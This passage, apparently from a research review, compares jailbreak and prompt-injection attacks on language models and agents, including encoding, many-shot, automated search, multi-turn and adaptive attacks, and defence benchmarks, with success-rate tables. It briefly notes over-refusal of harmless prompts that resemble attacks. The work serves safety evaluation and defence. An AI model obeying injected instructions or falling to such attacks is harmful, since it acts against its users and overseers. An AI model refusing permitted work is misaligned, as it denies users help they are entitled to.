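This only works if the model can decode the request. A weak model fails to make sense of the prompt and gives a harmless answer. A stronger model can read it, and then the outcome depends on whether its refusals extend to that form. A simple way to write this is:

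harmful-answer rate = share of requests decoded × share of decoded requests not refused

This assumes that the model answers every decoded request it doesn't refuse. Here are three imaginary models:

| Model | Decodes | Refuses once decoded | Gives a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Strong, with little safety training in this form | 90% | 20% | 72% |
| Strong, with good safety training in this form | 90% | 95% | 4.5% |

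The first and third models get almost the same score for opposite reasons. If the developer of the weak model improves only its general abilities, that model could become like the second.

Test results fit parts of this pattern. In the tests by Chu and colleagues, Base64 worked on 49% of questions with GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, but on 1% or 2% with the less capable PaLM 2 and ChatGLM3. Translation may be an example of the last stage. Rare-language prompts succeeded 68.5% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo in the study by Xu and colleagues, but between 13% and 28% of the time on the four models from 2025. The newer models are unlikely to be worse at languages, so the drop is more likely due to better safety training.

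A model's capability doesn't fully predict how often attacks succeed. In the same study, the cipher attack succeeded on 68% of requests to Mistral 7B, the highest rate among the ten models, but on only 9.5% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Hong and colleagues measured failed decoding more directly by comparing each model's answers to the same requests with and without an attack. They tested six commercial or hosted models and five small ones that they ran themselves. Averaged over 16 attacks, about a fifth of requests in each group went from a safe answer to a harmful one. Another 20.3% went from harmful to safe in the small models, compared with 4.2% in the larger ones. Ministral 8B answered 55.2% of the plain requests harmfully, but only 24.8% under attack. In some cases, a small model answered the direct question, but its response to the version in code, reversed text or ASCII art showed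 that it couldn't parse the request.

Attackers can make an encoded message easier for a model to read by explaining how to decode it. CodeChameleon does this, and it was the strongest attack in that study on GPT-4.1 (94%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (68%). Claude Sonnet 4 answered only 1% of the same requests in plain English. Encoding can therefore be effective despite its low average in the MLCommons results. As Maple and colleagues note, that average may combine models that couldn't read the prompts with models that read and refused them.

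How well a defence works also depends on the form of encoding. In the study by Chu and colleagues, a filter that flags improbable text cut the success rate of Zulu translations from 30% to 4% but did nothing against Base64. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the detector of internal activity stopped every cipher attack that had succeeded on the two small models, but only 20% and 49% of the successful translations. Decoding the prompt before screening it is a more general defence, but it only covers encodings the defender has anticipated. The output also needs to be decoded and screened, since an attacker can ask for the reply in cipher.

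### Many-shot prompting

In many-shot prompting, the attacker fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds the real request at the end, with no need to disguise it. Language models pick up patterns from examples in the prompt, an ability called in-context learning. These examples show an assistant complying, and that pattern competes with the refusals the model learned in training. The attacker can include more examples when the model accepts longer prompts.

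Developers can't simply train away a model's ability to learn from examples in a prompt, because people regularly use it to show the model what they want. They can limit prompt length, screen for long runs of harmful examples, or check the answer before the user sees it.

The closest evidence in the four studies comes from a few-shot attack, which uses fewer examples. Hong and colleagues ran it on their five small models, and it succeeded 81% to 98% of the time on four of them. A crude output filter lowered its average success rate by 72 percentage points. But the attack also uses the model's internals to search for text that helps it succeed, so it is unclear from these numbers how much the examples contributed. The team could not run it on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4 because it requires access to those internals.

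Neither Chu and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues tested a many-shot attack, and MLCommons keeps its list of attacks secret. These comparisons therefore don't show how well current commercial models resist a prompt with hundreds of examples.

### Which hazards and models changed most

In the MLCommons results, the requests that models refused most reliably in plain form were the ones where attacks made the most difference.

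| Hazard category | Resilience gap (points) | Unsafe, plain | Unsafe, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 15.11 | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 14.20 | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 9.57 | 5.21% | 14.78% |
| Hate | 4.08 | 17.71% | 21.79% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 1.99 | 14.06% | 16.05% |
| Sexual content | −2.64 | 20.31% | 17.67% |

Maple and colleagues explain that these hazards have the most refusal behaviour for an attack to remove. Under attack, the rates for all eleven hazards were within eight percentage points of one another. A developer who looked only at plain requests would think the model was about ten times safer on violent crime than on hate, and would badly underestimate what an attacker could get. The plain rates are rough, though, because each comes from 192 responses (24 seeds on each of eight models), so the 1.56% for violent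 crimes is three unsafe answers.

The three smaller models had an average resilience gap of about 21 points. One of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, was also used to generate prompts for one attack and to select attack settings, which may have widened its measured gap. The average over all eight models was 7.57 points, so the five larger models averaged slightly below zero if each model counts equally. GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3 points. Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to the plain requests.

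Maple and colleagues offer several explanations and can't yet choose between them:

- The models failed to decode or follow the altered prompts.
- The judge failed to understand harmful answers in unusual formats and marked them as safe.
- The models recognised the signs of a jailbreak and refused because of those.

Failed decoding seems the least likely explanation for the whole pattern. Hong and colleagues saw it mostly in small models, but the models that improved under attack here were large, and the small ones got much worse. Recognition has some independent support from a study by Chu and colleagues, in which Llama 3 answered 39% of the plain questions but none of them inside the most popular role-play template. The template itself apparently led it to refuse. Chance could also account for a small negative gap, because each model's plain rate comes from only 264 responses.

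A fairly simple way to help separate these explanations would be to put a harmless question inside the same attack. A model that refuses the question is reacting to the attack's format, while one that answers sensibly can evidently read that format. Maple and colleagues say they may test the two kinds of refusal separately in future.

The answer affects how highly to rate the three models. Refusing known jailbreak wording helps protect against people who copy attacks from the internet, but it may protect much less against new wording. It can also block a novelist or programmer whose harmless prompt resembles an attack.

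### Popular templates and the filters that stop them

*JailbreakRadar* makes the difference between a successful attack and a practical one especially clear. Chu and colleagues took the three most popular prompts from a jailbreak-sharing website and compared them with 14 attacks from research. They then tested the attacks against eight added defences, including Prompt-Guard, a small classifier from Meta that screens prompts. These are average success rates for five of the attacks:

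| Attack | No added defence | Prompt-Guard | All eight defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, a role-play template | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Developer mode, version 2 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 | 16% | 16% | 2% |
| Zulu translation | 30% | 29% | 4% |
| DrAttack | 63% | 57% | 36% |

AIM is easier to filter than DrAttack, although the two look equally dangerous in the first column. AIM puts nearly the same text around every question, and ordinary users don't write anything like it, so a classifier can learn to spot it. A test of the bare model would therefore overstate AIM's threat to a product with such a filter. An evaluation that tried only popular templates on the filtered product would understate the threat, because it would miss DrAttack.

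As a baseline for the first column, models answered 42% of the questions with no attack, largely because the set includes topics such as political campaigning and adult content, which company policies restrict but models often discuss. For questions about illegal activities, the rate rose from 3% without an attack to an average of 42% with one.

Blocking attacks is easy if it doesn't matter how much the defence degrades the model for ordinary users. Hong and colleagues tested an output filter that cut average attack success on the six commercial or hosted models from 26.5% to 2.7%, but also cut their accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions by 60.6 percentage points. A defence that routes requests by their apparent intent and risk did far better on the small models, where it cut attack success from 37.9% to 6.9% and accuracy by 4 points.

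All nine models in *JailbreakRadar* date from 2023 and 2024. DeepSeek-V3, the newest, was the most vulnerable, with an average success rate of 75%. Its successor DeepSeek-V4-Pro is one of the three models that did better under attack in the MLCommons test, although the two studies used different requests, attacks and judges. The newer commercial models that Hong and colleagues tested give a more direct comparison, because they faced the same 16 attacks as DeepSeek-V3:

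| Model | Plain requests | Average over 16 attacks | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.0% | 49.2% | 91.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 38.9% | 94.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.0% | 11.0% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.0% | 9.2% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0% | 4.7% | 41.8% |

The averages have fallen a lot, and most published single-prompt attacks now rarely succeed against the best of these models. The last column has improved much less. An attacker needs only one method that works, and the strongest attack differed across the three most resistant models. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash are about a year old, and none of the four studies covers the closed models that have since replaced them.

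## How do automated search and multi-turn attacks change the picture?

An attacker whose prompt fails can change it and try again, and a program can do this thousands of times. An attacker can also spread a request over a conversation. In both cases, the success rate depends on the number of attempts or turns as well as on the kind of attack.

### One loop, several ways to search

Most automated attacks follow the same loop, which *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) divides into four steps. The program proposes candidate prompts, scores the target's responses, selects the most promising prompts and updates its search before proposing more. It stops when a prompt works or the budget runs out.

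The methods differ mainly in how they propose prompts. GCG, from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), adds a string of tokens to the prompt. It uses the model's gradients to estimate which token swaps in that string would make a harmful answer more likely, tests a batch of swaps, keeps the best and repeats. PAIR, from *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), uses a second language model, the attacker, to read the target's refusal and rewrite the whole prompt. TAP also uses an attacker model but explores several lines of rewriting at once. Evolutionary search keeps a pool of prompts and alters the highest-scoring ones.

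The simplest method is repeated sampling. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, randomly scrambled letters and changed capitals in a request, and sent new versions until one worked. Their program did not use failed attempts to update later ones.

| Method | Access needed | Queries per request |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | The model's parameters | 256,000 (500 steps of 512) |
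| PAIR | Outputs only, plus an attacker model | Often a few dozen or fewer |
| TAP | Outputs only, plus an attacker model | Depends on the size of the tree |
| Evolutionary search by Nasr and colleagues | Outputs, plus attacker and critic models | Up to 800 |
| Best-of-N | Outputs only | 100 to 10,000 |

An attacker can't run GCG directly on a closed model, but can run it on an open one and test whether the resulting string also works on the closed one. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which reprints the PAIR work, reports that methods such as GCG need more than 250 times as many queries as PAIR. In the 2023 tests, PAIR succeeded on 73% of requests with Gemini but did poorly on Llama 2 and the Claude models. GCG succeeded on only 2% of requests with Llama 2.

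Any method that learns from its failures also needs a useful score. If the score records only "refused" or "answered", the program can't rank two refused prompts by how close they came to working. Nasr and colleagues therefore had a critic model rate each attempt from 1 to 10. But a search can also exploit mistakes in its score. In one experiment, the attacker raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, although this was little evidence of whether the defence worked. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

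### The same search can find different families

The name of a search method is a poor guide to which attack families it tested. Nasr and colleagues didn't tell their evolutionary search which techniques to use, and it tried Base64 and other encodings, several languages, data formats such as JSON, and text disguised as system logs. In a separate experiment, they trained an attacker model by rewarding it for successful prompts, one of which framed the request as research for a spy thriller. They noticed no completely new strategy among the evolutionary search's prompts, so it was mainly finding versions of known families that suited the target.

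Conversely, a tester can run one search method over prompts from different families. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with repeated sampling in *Depth, Not Breadth*. In one attack, they sent each of 100 harmful requests 100 times with random character changes. In the other, they rewrote each request as a code-completion task and sent the same prompt 100 times, relying on randomness in the model's answers. With no defence, both attacks succeeded for most requests on all three models in the main comparison.

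They then added SAGE, a published defence that instructs the model to assess a request before answering it. On Llama 3.1 8B, the character changes now succeeded on 3% of requests and the code version on 67%. A tester who had tried only the character changes would have concluded that SAGE stops repeated sampling almost completely.

The 67% includes answers that described the harmful behaviour only in general terms. Counting only answers with specific, usable details lowers the figure to 24%.

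A further experiment on the same model separated the kind of encoding from the amount of variation between tries. Against SAGE, changing the encoding while keeping the prompt fixed raised the number of broken requests from 7 to 67. Against a classifier that screened prompts, variation mattered instead, and varying the prompt while keeping the encoding fixed raised the number from 13 to 57. An evaluation therefore needs to report both the attack family and the search method, because a defence can be strong against one and weak against the other.

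### What a hundred tries can do

If every try has the same independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 2% and k = 100, the chance that every try fails is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the attacker has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

Real tries fit this formula less neatly, mainly because some requests are much easier to break than others. Suppose each try has a 4% chance of success on half the requests in a test and no chance on the other half. The average is still 2%, but 100 tries per request will break only about 49% of the requests, because extra tries don't help on the half that can't be broken.

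The results for the code-completion attack against SAGE show how large this effect can be. The third column below applies the formula to the average one-try rate, as if every request were equally easy.

| Model | One try | Formula's forecast for 100 tries | Measured over 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.69% | 99% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.77% | 83% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.22% | 20% | 15% |

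The forecast for Qwen is almost four times too high, so the successes there must be concentrated on relatively few requests.

Repeated tries may also not be separate tries. In their first experiment, Zhang, Liu and colleagues sent an identical prompt each time with the model's randomness turned off, so their hundred tries were essentially one try repeated. When they found the problem, they turned the randomness back on, reran everything and recommended checking for repeated responses by counting how many different ones each request produces.

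A defence can add randomness of its own. On Gemma 2 9B, SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual tries and LlamaGuard, a separate classifier, stopped 95.6%. But after 100 tries per request, SAGE had failed on 12 requests and LlamaGuard on 10. SAGE makes its safety decision in the same random generation as the answer, so repeating a prompt gives an attacker another chance, which it would not do against a classifier that always gives the same verdict on the same prompt. Zhang, Liu and colleagues present this as a description of the systems they tested, not as a proven cause, but it is a good reason to be wary of a defence's average score.

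### How success grows with more tries

Hughes and colleagues measured how often repeated sampling could jailbreak the leading models of 2024. Asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet each unaltered question once succeeded 0.6% of the time. Trying randomly altered versions succeeded for 41% of requests within 100 tries and 78% within 10,000. On GPT-4o, the success rate was about 50% after 100 tries, which cost $9, and 89% after 10,000. People reviewed the answers the judge had flagged, so these figures are more trustworthy than most success rates measured over many tries.

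Both repeating the request and altering it helped. Across 500 tries on three leading models, altered requests succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as the plain request resent unchanged. But a successful prompt, when sent again, produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time. This is less of a problem for an attacker who can recognise a good answer, since they need it only once, than for someone who can't tell correct instructions from plausible nonsense.

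Testing 10,000 tries on every request is expensive, so researchers try to predict the result from fewer. One approach is to estimate each request's success chance per try from 100 tries, then calculate the chance of at least one success in a larger number. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found that this underestimated success at 1,000 tries, with an average error of 12 percentage points. The main problem is requests that never succeed in the sample. A request with a 0.5% success chance per try has about a 61% chance of failing all 100 tries. If it does, the estimate is zero, even though an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 1,000 tries.

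Feng and colleagues instead estimated how the success chances were spread across all the requests, including the very small ones. They assumed that the chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. For a large number of tries N, this gives:

Share of requests broken ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α)

Here C and α are constants fitted to the test data. A larger α means the number of unbroken requests falls faster as tries increase. This cut the average error at 1,000 tries to 1.7 points.

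The same study found that the ranking of attacks can reverse with more tries. ADV-LLM, a model trained to write strings that are added to a request, beat random character changes on GPT-4.1 mini when each had one try. By 15 tries, the random changes had overtaken it. At 1,000 tries, they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

Researchers disagree about the shape of these curves. Hughes and colleagues and Feng and colleagues both describe power laws. Under the version above, every tenfold increase in tries reduces the share of unbroken requests by the same factor. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that this factor grows with the number of tries. In tests of up to 10,000 tries on two small Qwen models, a curve fitted to the first 100 tries typically predicted the share of unbroken requests to within a factor of about 1.2. The beta method was off by a factor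 of about 1.7 on one model and 1.9 on the other. Most of these tests added noise directly to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which an ordinary customer can't do, but a smaller check with character changes gave a similar pattern.

Biroli also explains why some curves seem to speed up suddenly at the end. In a test with a few hundred requests, eventually only the hardest one is left, and the curve then reflects that request rather than the model's general behaviour.

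Over many tries, the judge's errors accumulate along with the attacker's successes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, then after 100 harmless answers per request it will have flagged at least one for about 63% of requests. In Biroli's experiments, one judge flagged 4.4% of answers and another flagged 0.3% of the same answers. Human reviewers agreed with 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. Under stricter labels, up to 43 of the 400 requests had no successful attack in 10,000 tries, while the looser judge counted a success on even the smaller model's hardest request after roughly 100. A success rate over many tries is therefore hard to interpret unless someone has checked the judge on the same kind of answers.

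### Attacks spread over a conversation

In the multi-turn attack Crescendo, the attacker starts with a harmless question on a related subject and asks for slightly more each time, building on the model's replies. By the time the request is clearly harmful, the model's earlier replies already follow much of the attacker's framing. Another attack splits a harmful request into innocent-looking fragments and later asks the model to recombine them. A filter that checks one message at a time may not flag any of them.

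Other attacks start with a plan for the conversation. X-Teaming uses several language models to draft the plan, write each message, improve messages that fail, and revise the plan when it stops working. ActorAttack (also called ActorBreaker) builds the conversation around people or roles connected with the harmful subject, and switches to another when the current one seems less likely to work.

Human red-teamers also write multi-turn jailbreaks. Li and colleagues (2024) published a dataset of them, labelled by technique. The labels cover seven techniques and are based partly on the red-teamers' own notes. *Guarding the Guardrails* cites that study as finding that existing defences were not robust to multi-turn jailbreaks, and attributes this to the habit of testing defences only on single prompts.

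*AJAR* (Dou and Yang, 2026) tested three multi-turn attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with at most seven turns and three retries per turn. Crescendo succeeded on 91% of 200 requests, X-Teaming on 76% and ActorAttack on 51%. Crescendo's judge used different instructions, so the gap between it and the other two is uncertain. Giving the model access to software tools lowered Crescendo's success rate to 78% and X-Teaming's to 55.5%, possibly because the tool calls interrupted the attacks' gradual build-up. ActorAttack's success rate rose to 56%.

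GPT-5 was harder to break, but how much harder depends on the test's rules. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, ran five multi-turn attacks on 159 requests. They first used each attack's original settings, with up to 50 exchanges with the target, and then allowed every attack at most ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts. Finally, they counted a success under the ten-exchange limit only if three judges agreed. These are the results for GPT-5:

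| Attack | Up to 50 exchanges | Up to 10 exchanges | Up to 10, all judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |

Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door also build towards the harmful request in stages. They looked far stronger than Crescendo under their original rules, but weaker under the same rules for all three. Lenient judges had inflated both attacks' results, and a larger budget had also helped Chain of Attack. Crescendo's results hardly changed when it lost most of its budget, so it was using its exchanges efficiently.

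Zhang, Wei and colleagues then swapped parts between the attacks and found that the way an attack writes its messages mattered most. The two most successful attacks, Crescendo and X-Teaming, both write each message in response to the conversation so far. Combining Crescendo's message writing with X-Teaming's method for revising messages and deciding when to retry produced an attack that beat both originals on 19 of 21 models.

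### Do extra turns help, or only extra tries?

A five-turn attacker can learn from up to four replies before sending the last message, which an attacker with only one message cannot do. If the five-turn attack succeeds more often, the reason could be a distinct weakness in how the model handles conversations, or it could be that the attacker had more opportunities.

*AutoAdv* (2025) reports success rates of 86% over five turns and 35% for a single turn, and attributes the difference to gradual steering and feedback from the target. But five independent tries with a 35% chance each would succeed at least once about 88% of the time (1 − 0.65^5). Real repeated tries would probably succeed less often, because some requests are harder than others. Even so, extra tries could explain most of the gap.

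Counting a whole conversation as one attempt doesn't solve the problem either. *MultiBreak* (2026) gives single prompts and conversations one attempt each at the same harmful goals, and finds that conversations succeed more often, by a wider margin when they are longer. This is some evidence that multi-turn attacks exploit a distinct weakness. But a six-turn attempt still sends six messages. The single prompts also came from ADV-LLM, which adds strings to a request, so the comparison changed the attack family as well as the number of turns.

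There is also evidence that the separate turns are often unnecessary. *M2S* (2025) condensed multi-turn jailbreaks into single prompts, which succeeded about as often as the original conversations, and sometimes more often. This shows that a model can be vulnerable to the same material without the back-and-forth. But the attackers had already used a conversation to find material that worked, so the result leaves open whether an attacker restricted to single messages would have found it.

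*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024), however, compared prompts with identical content in single-turn and multi-turn form and found that the format could change the outcome for some requests. The effect ran in both directions, so protection against one form did not guarantee protection against the other.

The visible history can also work against the attacker. Dou and Yang observed that failed attempts left in the conversation made the target more resistant, so turns aren't just independent tries. They added a way to delete those attempts and continue from an earlier point, along with other changes to how the attack ran, and X-Teaming's success rate rose from 65% to 76%. Of the 47 requests on which only the new version succeeded, 36 involved at least one deletion.

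A fair comparison of single-turn and multi-turn attacks has to give both the same number of messages to the target. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) roughly does this by giving multi-turn attacks one conversation of at most five turns and adjusting the settings of single-turn methods so that they make a similar number of calls to the target. PAIR, for example, gets five rounds of rewriting. Its attacker model uses the earlier failures to revise the prompt, but the target's context never includes them. Matching the number of calls removes most of the advantage of extra tries, though the methods still differ in how they write prompts. A stricter experiment would use the same attacker model and judge for both types of attack and change only whether the target's context includes the earlier messages.

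Equal budgets also make it easier to compare how attacks use them. Zhang, Wei and colleagues ran Crescendo's message writer repeatedly with one fixed strategy and some randomness, while X-Teaming's message writer worked through a list of different strategies. The two eventually reached similar success rates, but Crescendo did so sooner. A long list of named strategies may add less variety than it appears to, if randomness alone can produce conversations that are just as different.

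Extra tries and feedback probably explain much of the large gaps between single-turn and multi-turn success rates. Conversation history still has some effect of its own, and testers can't assume that a model that resists one format will resist the other.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Developers of defences often test them on a fixed list of old attacks. These tests need few resources and are repeatable, but a defence can end up blocking the listed attacks without becoming much harder to break, because an adaptive attacker looks for something it misses.

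Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences in this way and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. The defences included protective instructions, extra training, filters and checks meant to be hidden from the attacker. Two were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks. RPO, which adds an optimised safety instruction, failed 98% of the time against the trained attacker model. Circuit Breakers, which retrains the model, failed 100% of the time. Hughes and colleagues had broken Circuit Breakers on only 52% of requests with 10,000 random variations. The choice of search can therefore matter more than the number of tries, although the two studies used different judging procedures.

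Most of the other defences target prompt injection. For these, the researchers used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for AI assistants that use tools, and compared its fixed attack with their evolutionary search. The results for GPT-5 mini show how little a fixed test can reveal:

| Defence on GPT-5 mini | Fixed attack | Search attack | Median queries when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75% | 58 |
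| Spotlighting (marks text by source) | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 0% | 69% | 38 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 0% | 75% | 45 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 49% | 82 |
| MELON (runs the task twice to spot injected orders) | 0% | 71% | 110 |

Every row, including the model with no defence, gets a perfect score against the fixed attack, so that test can't show whether any of the defences helped. The search suggests that Spotlighting and PIGuard made attacks harder on this model, while PromptGuard made no measurable difference. The exact rates are uncertain because the search ran only once per task and its results varied a lot between runs. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting barely helped, as the search succeeded 99% of the time with it and 100% without.

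More recently, SAGE's developers reported that it stopped 99% of attacks on average, but Zhang, Liu and colleagues got past it by combining a known encoding with a known method of repeated attempts.

Adaptive tests have their own limits. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to beat each defence and assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. Their results show that a determined attacker can break these defences, but not how often ordinary users would. Nasr and colleagues also warn against using the figures to rank defences, because the tests differed. When an adaptive attack fails, a better one may still succeed, so a failed attack is more reassuring when the testers put more effort into it.

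People remain an important part of that effort. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and compared its results with those of the evolutionary search on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69% with up to 800 queries each. The comparison favours the people, because many of them worked on each problem independently and the search had only one run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, one succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

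## How are prompt injection attacks on agents tested?

Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke are for agents, language models that carry out tasks using software tools such as an email account or a web browser. A prompt injection test needs a task for the agent, outside data for it to read, a place in that data to hide an instruction, and a way to check what the agent did.

### How a hidden instruction reaches an agent

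Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, give the example of a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attack works like this:

1. The model calls a tool that fetches the inbox.
2. The agent's software adds the text of the emails to the model's context, which is everything the model reads before choosing its next step. The context already contains the user's request.
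3. One email looks like marketing but includes an instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.
4. If the model treats this as an order, it calls the tool that marks the message as read.
5. The software carries out the call, which looks like any other.
6. The user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

The hidden instruction can compete with the user's request because the model reads both as text, which is also why an override can compete with the developer's rules. The attacker can also imitate a trusted source, for instance by writing as though the user had sent the message. The attacker doesn't need to choose a particular victim. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, someone can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and target every agent that summarises it.

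### Harmful text and unwanted actions

An indirect injection harms the user, who in a jailbreak is usually the attacker. The failure is an action the user didn't want or a leak of their data, rather than the harmful text a jailbreak produces. The action may be ordinary in itself, so the defence has to account for where the instruction came from.

Anthropic therefore runs checks at two points in many of its products. A detector inspects tool output before the model acts on it, and in the company's coding product a classifier also blocks risky tool calls. The formal model in *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark for tool-using agents, has a similar gate that can allow a call, block it or hold it for review.

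Prompt injection tests are also scored differently from jailbreak tests. A jailbreak judge has to decide whether a piece of writing is harmful, while a program can often check whether an agent took a specific action, such as sending a particular file to a particular address. The program's check is more reliable, but it covers only the actions that the testers thought to define.

A model that refuses more harmful requests than another can still be easier to hijack through prompt injection. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's own model, Beam, with other open-weight models. GPT-OSS-120B refused or redirected 72% to 95% of harmful requests, depending on the hazard category, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did so for 44% to 65%. But when the testers hid an instruction in a tool's output, GPT-OSS-120B carried it out 32.5% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0.9% of the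 time.

Even for jailbreaks, results from a text-only test may not carry over to an agent. In Dou and Yang's tests, access to tools barely changed ActorAttack's overall success rate, but it changed which requests the attack worked on. Of the 200 requests, the attack worked on 42 only with tools and on 32 only without them. Some of these differences may be chance variation between runs.

### InjecAgent, AgentDojo and WASP

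Three benchmarks from 2024 and 2025 shaped how researchers test injection. Two of them, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, put the injection in a tool's output. InjecAgent has 1,054 cases, grouped by the kind of harm the attacker wants. AgentDojo has 629 cases, set in simulated environments where the agent has to work through a task. In their audit, Iyer and colleagues place both benchmarks in the same two cells of the grid.

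AgentDojo pairs an ordinary user task with an attacker's goal and scores them separately, so an agent can complete both, either or neither. The user-task score is needed because an agent that does nothing would never carry out the attacker's goal. On one of Reflection AI's tests, Nemotron 3 Ultra carried out only 4.6% of the injected goals. That rate is low partly because the model is less able to complete tasks in general, as it finished only 21.7% of user tasks when there was no attack.

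Having two scores also lets researchers define success in different ways. In the human competition run by Nasr and colleagues, an attack succeeded only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's, while the automated attacks needed only the attacker's task to be completed. People beat the search program despite this stricter rule.

WASP tests web-browsing agents and measures separately how often an attack diverts the agent and how often the agent completes the attacker's goal. For example, an agent that reads an injected instruction to change a password might open the settings page but fail to make the change. Counting only completed attacks would make this agent look secure, although a more capable agent with the same weakness would change the password. The diversion rate alone would overstate the present damage.

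### Recent models against one fixed message

The original scores on these benchmarks describe models that developers have since replaced. Reflection AI reran AgentDojo's tasks on eleven recent models in November 2026, using its own software to run the agents, so the results aren't comparable with public AgentDojo scores. Every attack used the same message, which posed as the user and asked the agent to complete the attacker's goal first. The testers then repeated the attacks with a short policy telling the agent to treat tool output as data and ignore any instructions in it. These are six of the models:

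| Model | Attack success | Attack success with policy | User tasks completed, no attack | User tasks completed under attack, no policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 93.8% | 91.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.8% | 88.9% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% | 87.6% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 0.5% | 85.6% | 67.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 5.2% | 75.3% | 62.9% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% | 83.5% | 51.2% |

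The test still identifies weak models, but five of the eleven scored below 1%, so the strongest are hard to rank. A zero means only that one message failed 949 times. GPT-5 mini, for example, had a perfect score against AgentDojo's fixed attack but not against a search program. The policy's effect is also hard to interpret, because the policy warns against exactly the kind of message the testers used, and they didn't try to write messages that would get around it.

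### Recent models against an attacker that adapts

Reflection AI also hired Gray Swan, a security company whose automated attacker, Shade, makes up to 200 attempts at each scenario. Individual injection attempts against Beam rarely worked, but in the group of tests that included injection, a persistent search could still find a successful attack in most scenarios.

Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1, which came out in September 2026, show a similar contrast. On a fixed collection of injections from Gray Swan's competitions, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 0.3% chance of success in coding scenarios. Shade, in a different set of coding scenarios, succeeded on 9.26% of attempts. These are Shade's results against three Claude models, all with extended reasoning turned on:

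| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts with injection detectors | Scenarios broken with injection detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Shade's attempts succeeded less than a third as often against Opus 5 as against Fable 5.1, but Shade eventually broke nearly as many scenarios on Opus 5. The detectors cut the success rate per attempt on Fable 5.1 by 78%, but reduced the number of broken scenarios by only 42%. The scenario count is probably more relevant to a company worried about a single serious leak.

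These rates don't predict how often real attacks succeed. Gray Swan had trained Shade on the same 40 scenarios, using earlier Claude models. A real attacker usually doesn't know the target's setup so well, and repeated attempts may get noticed.

Results also vary with the agent's task. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Publishing only the coding result would have given a very misleading picture of the model.

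The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios where it worked as an agent in a web browser. This result depends on who wrote the attacks and for which model. In its later browser tests of Fable 5.1, Anthropic used attacks that testers had first developed against the older Opus 4.7. If the Opus 5 test also used attacks developed against an older model, attacks tailored to Opus 5 might succeed more often.

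### Two public competitions

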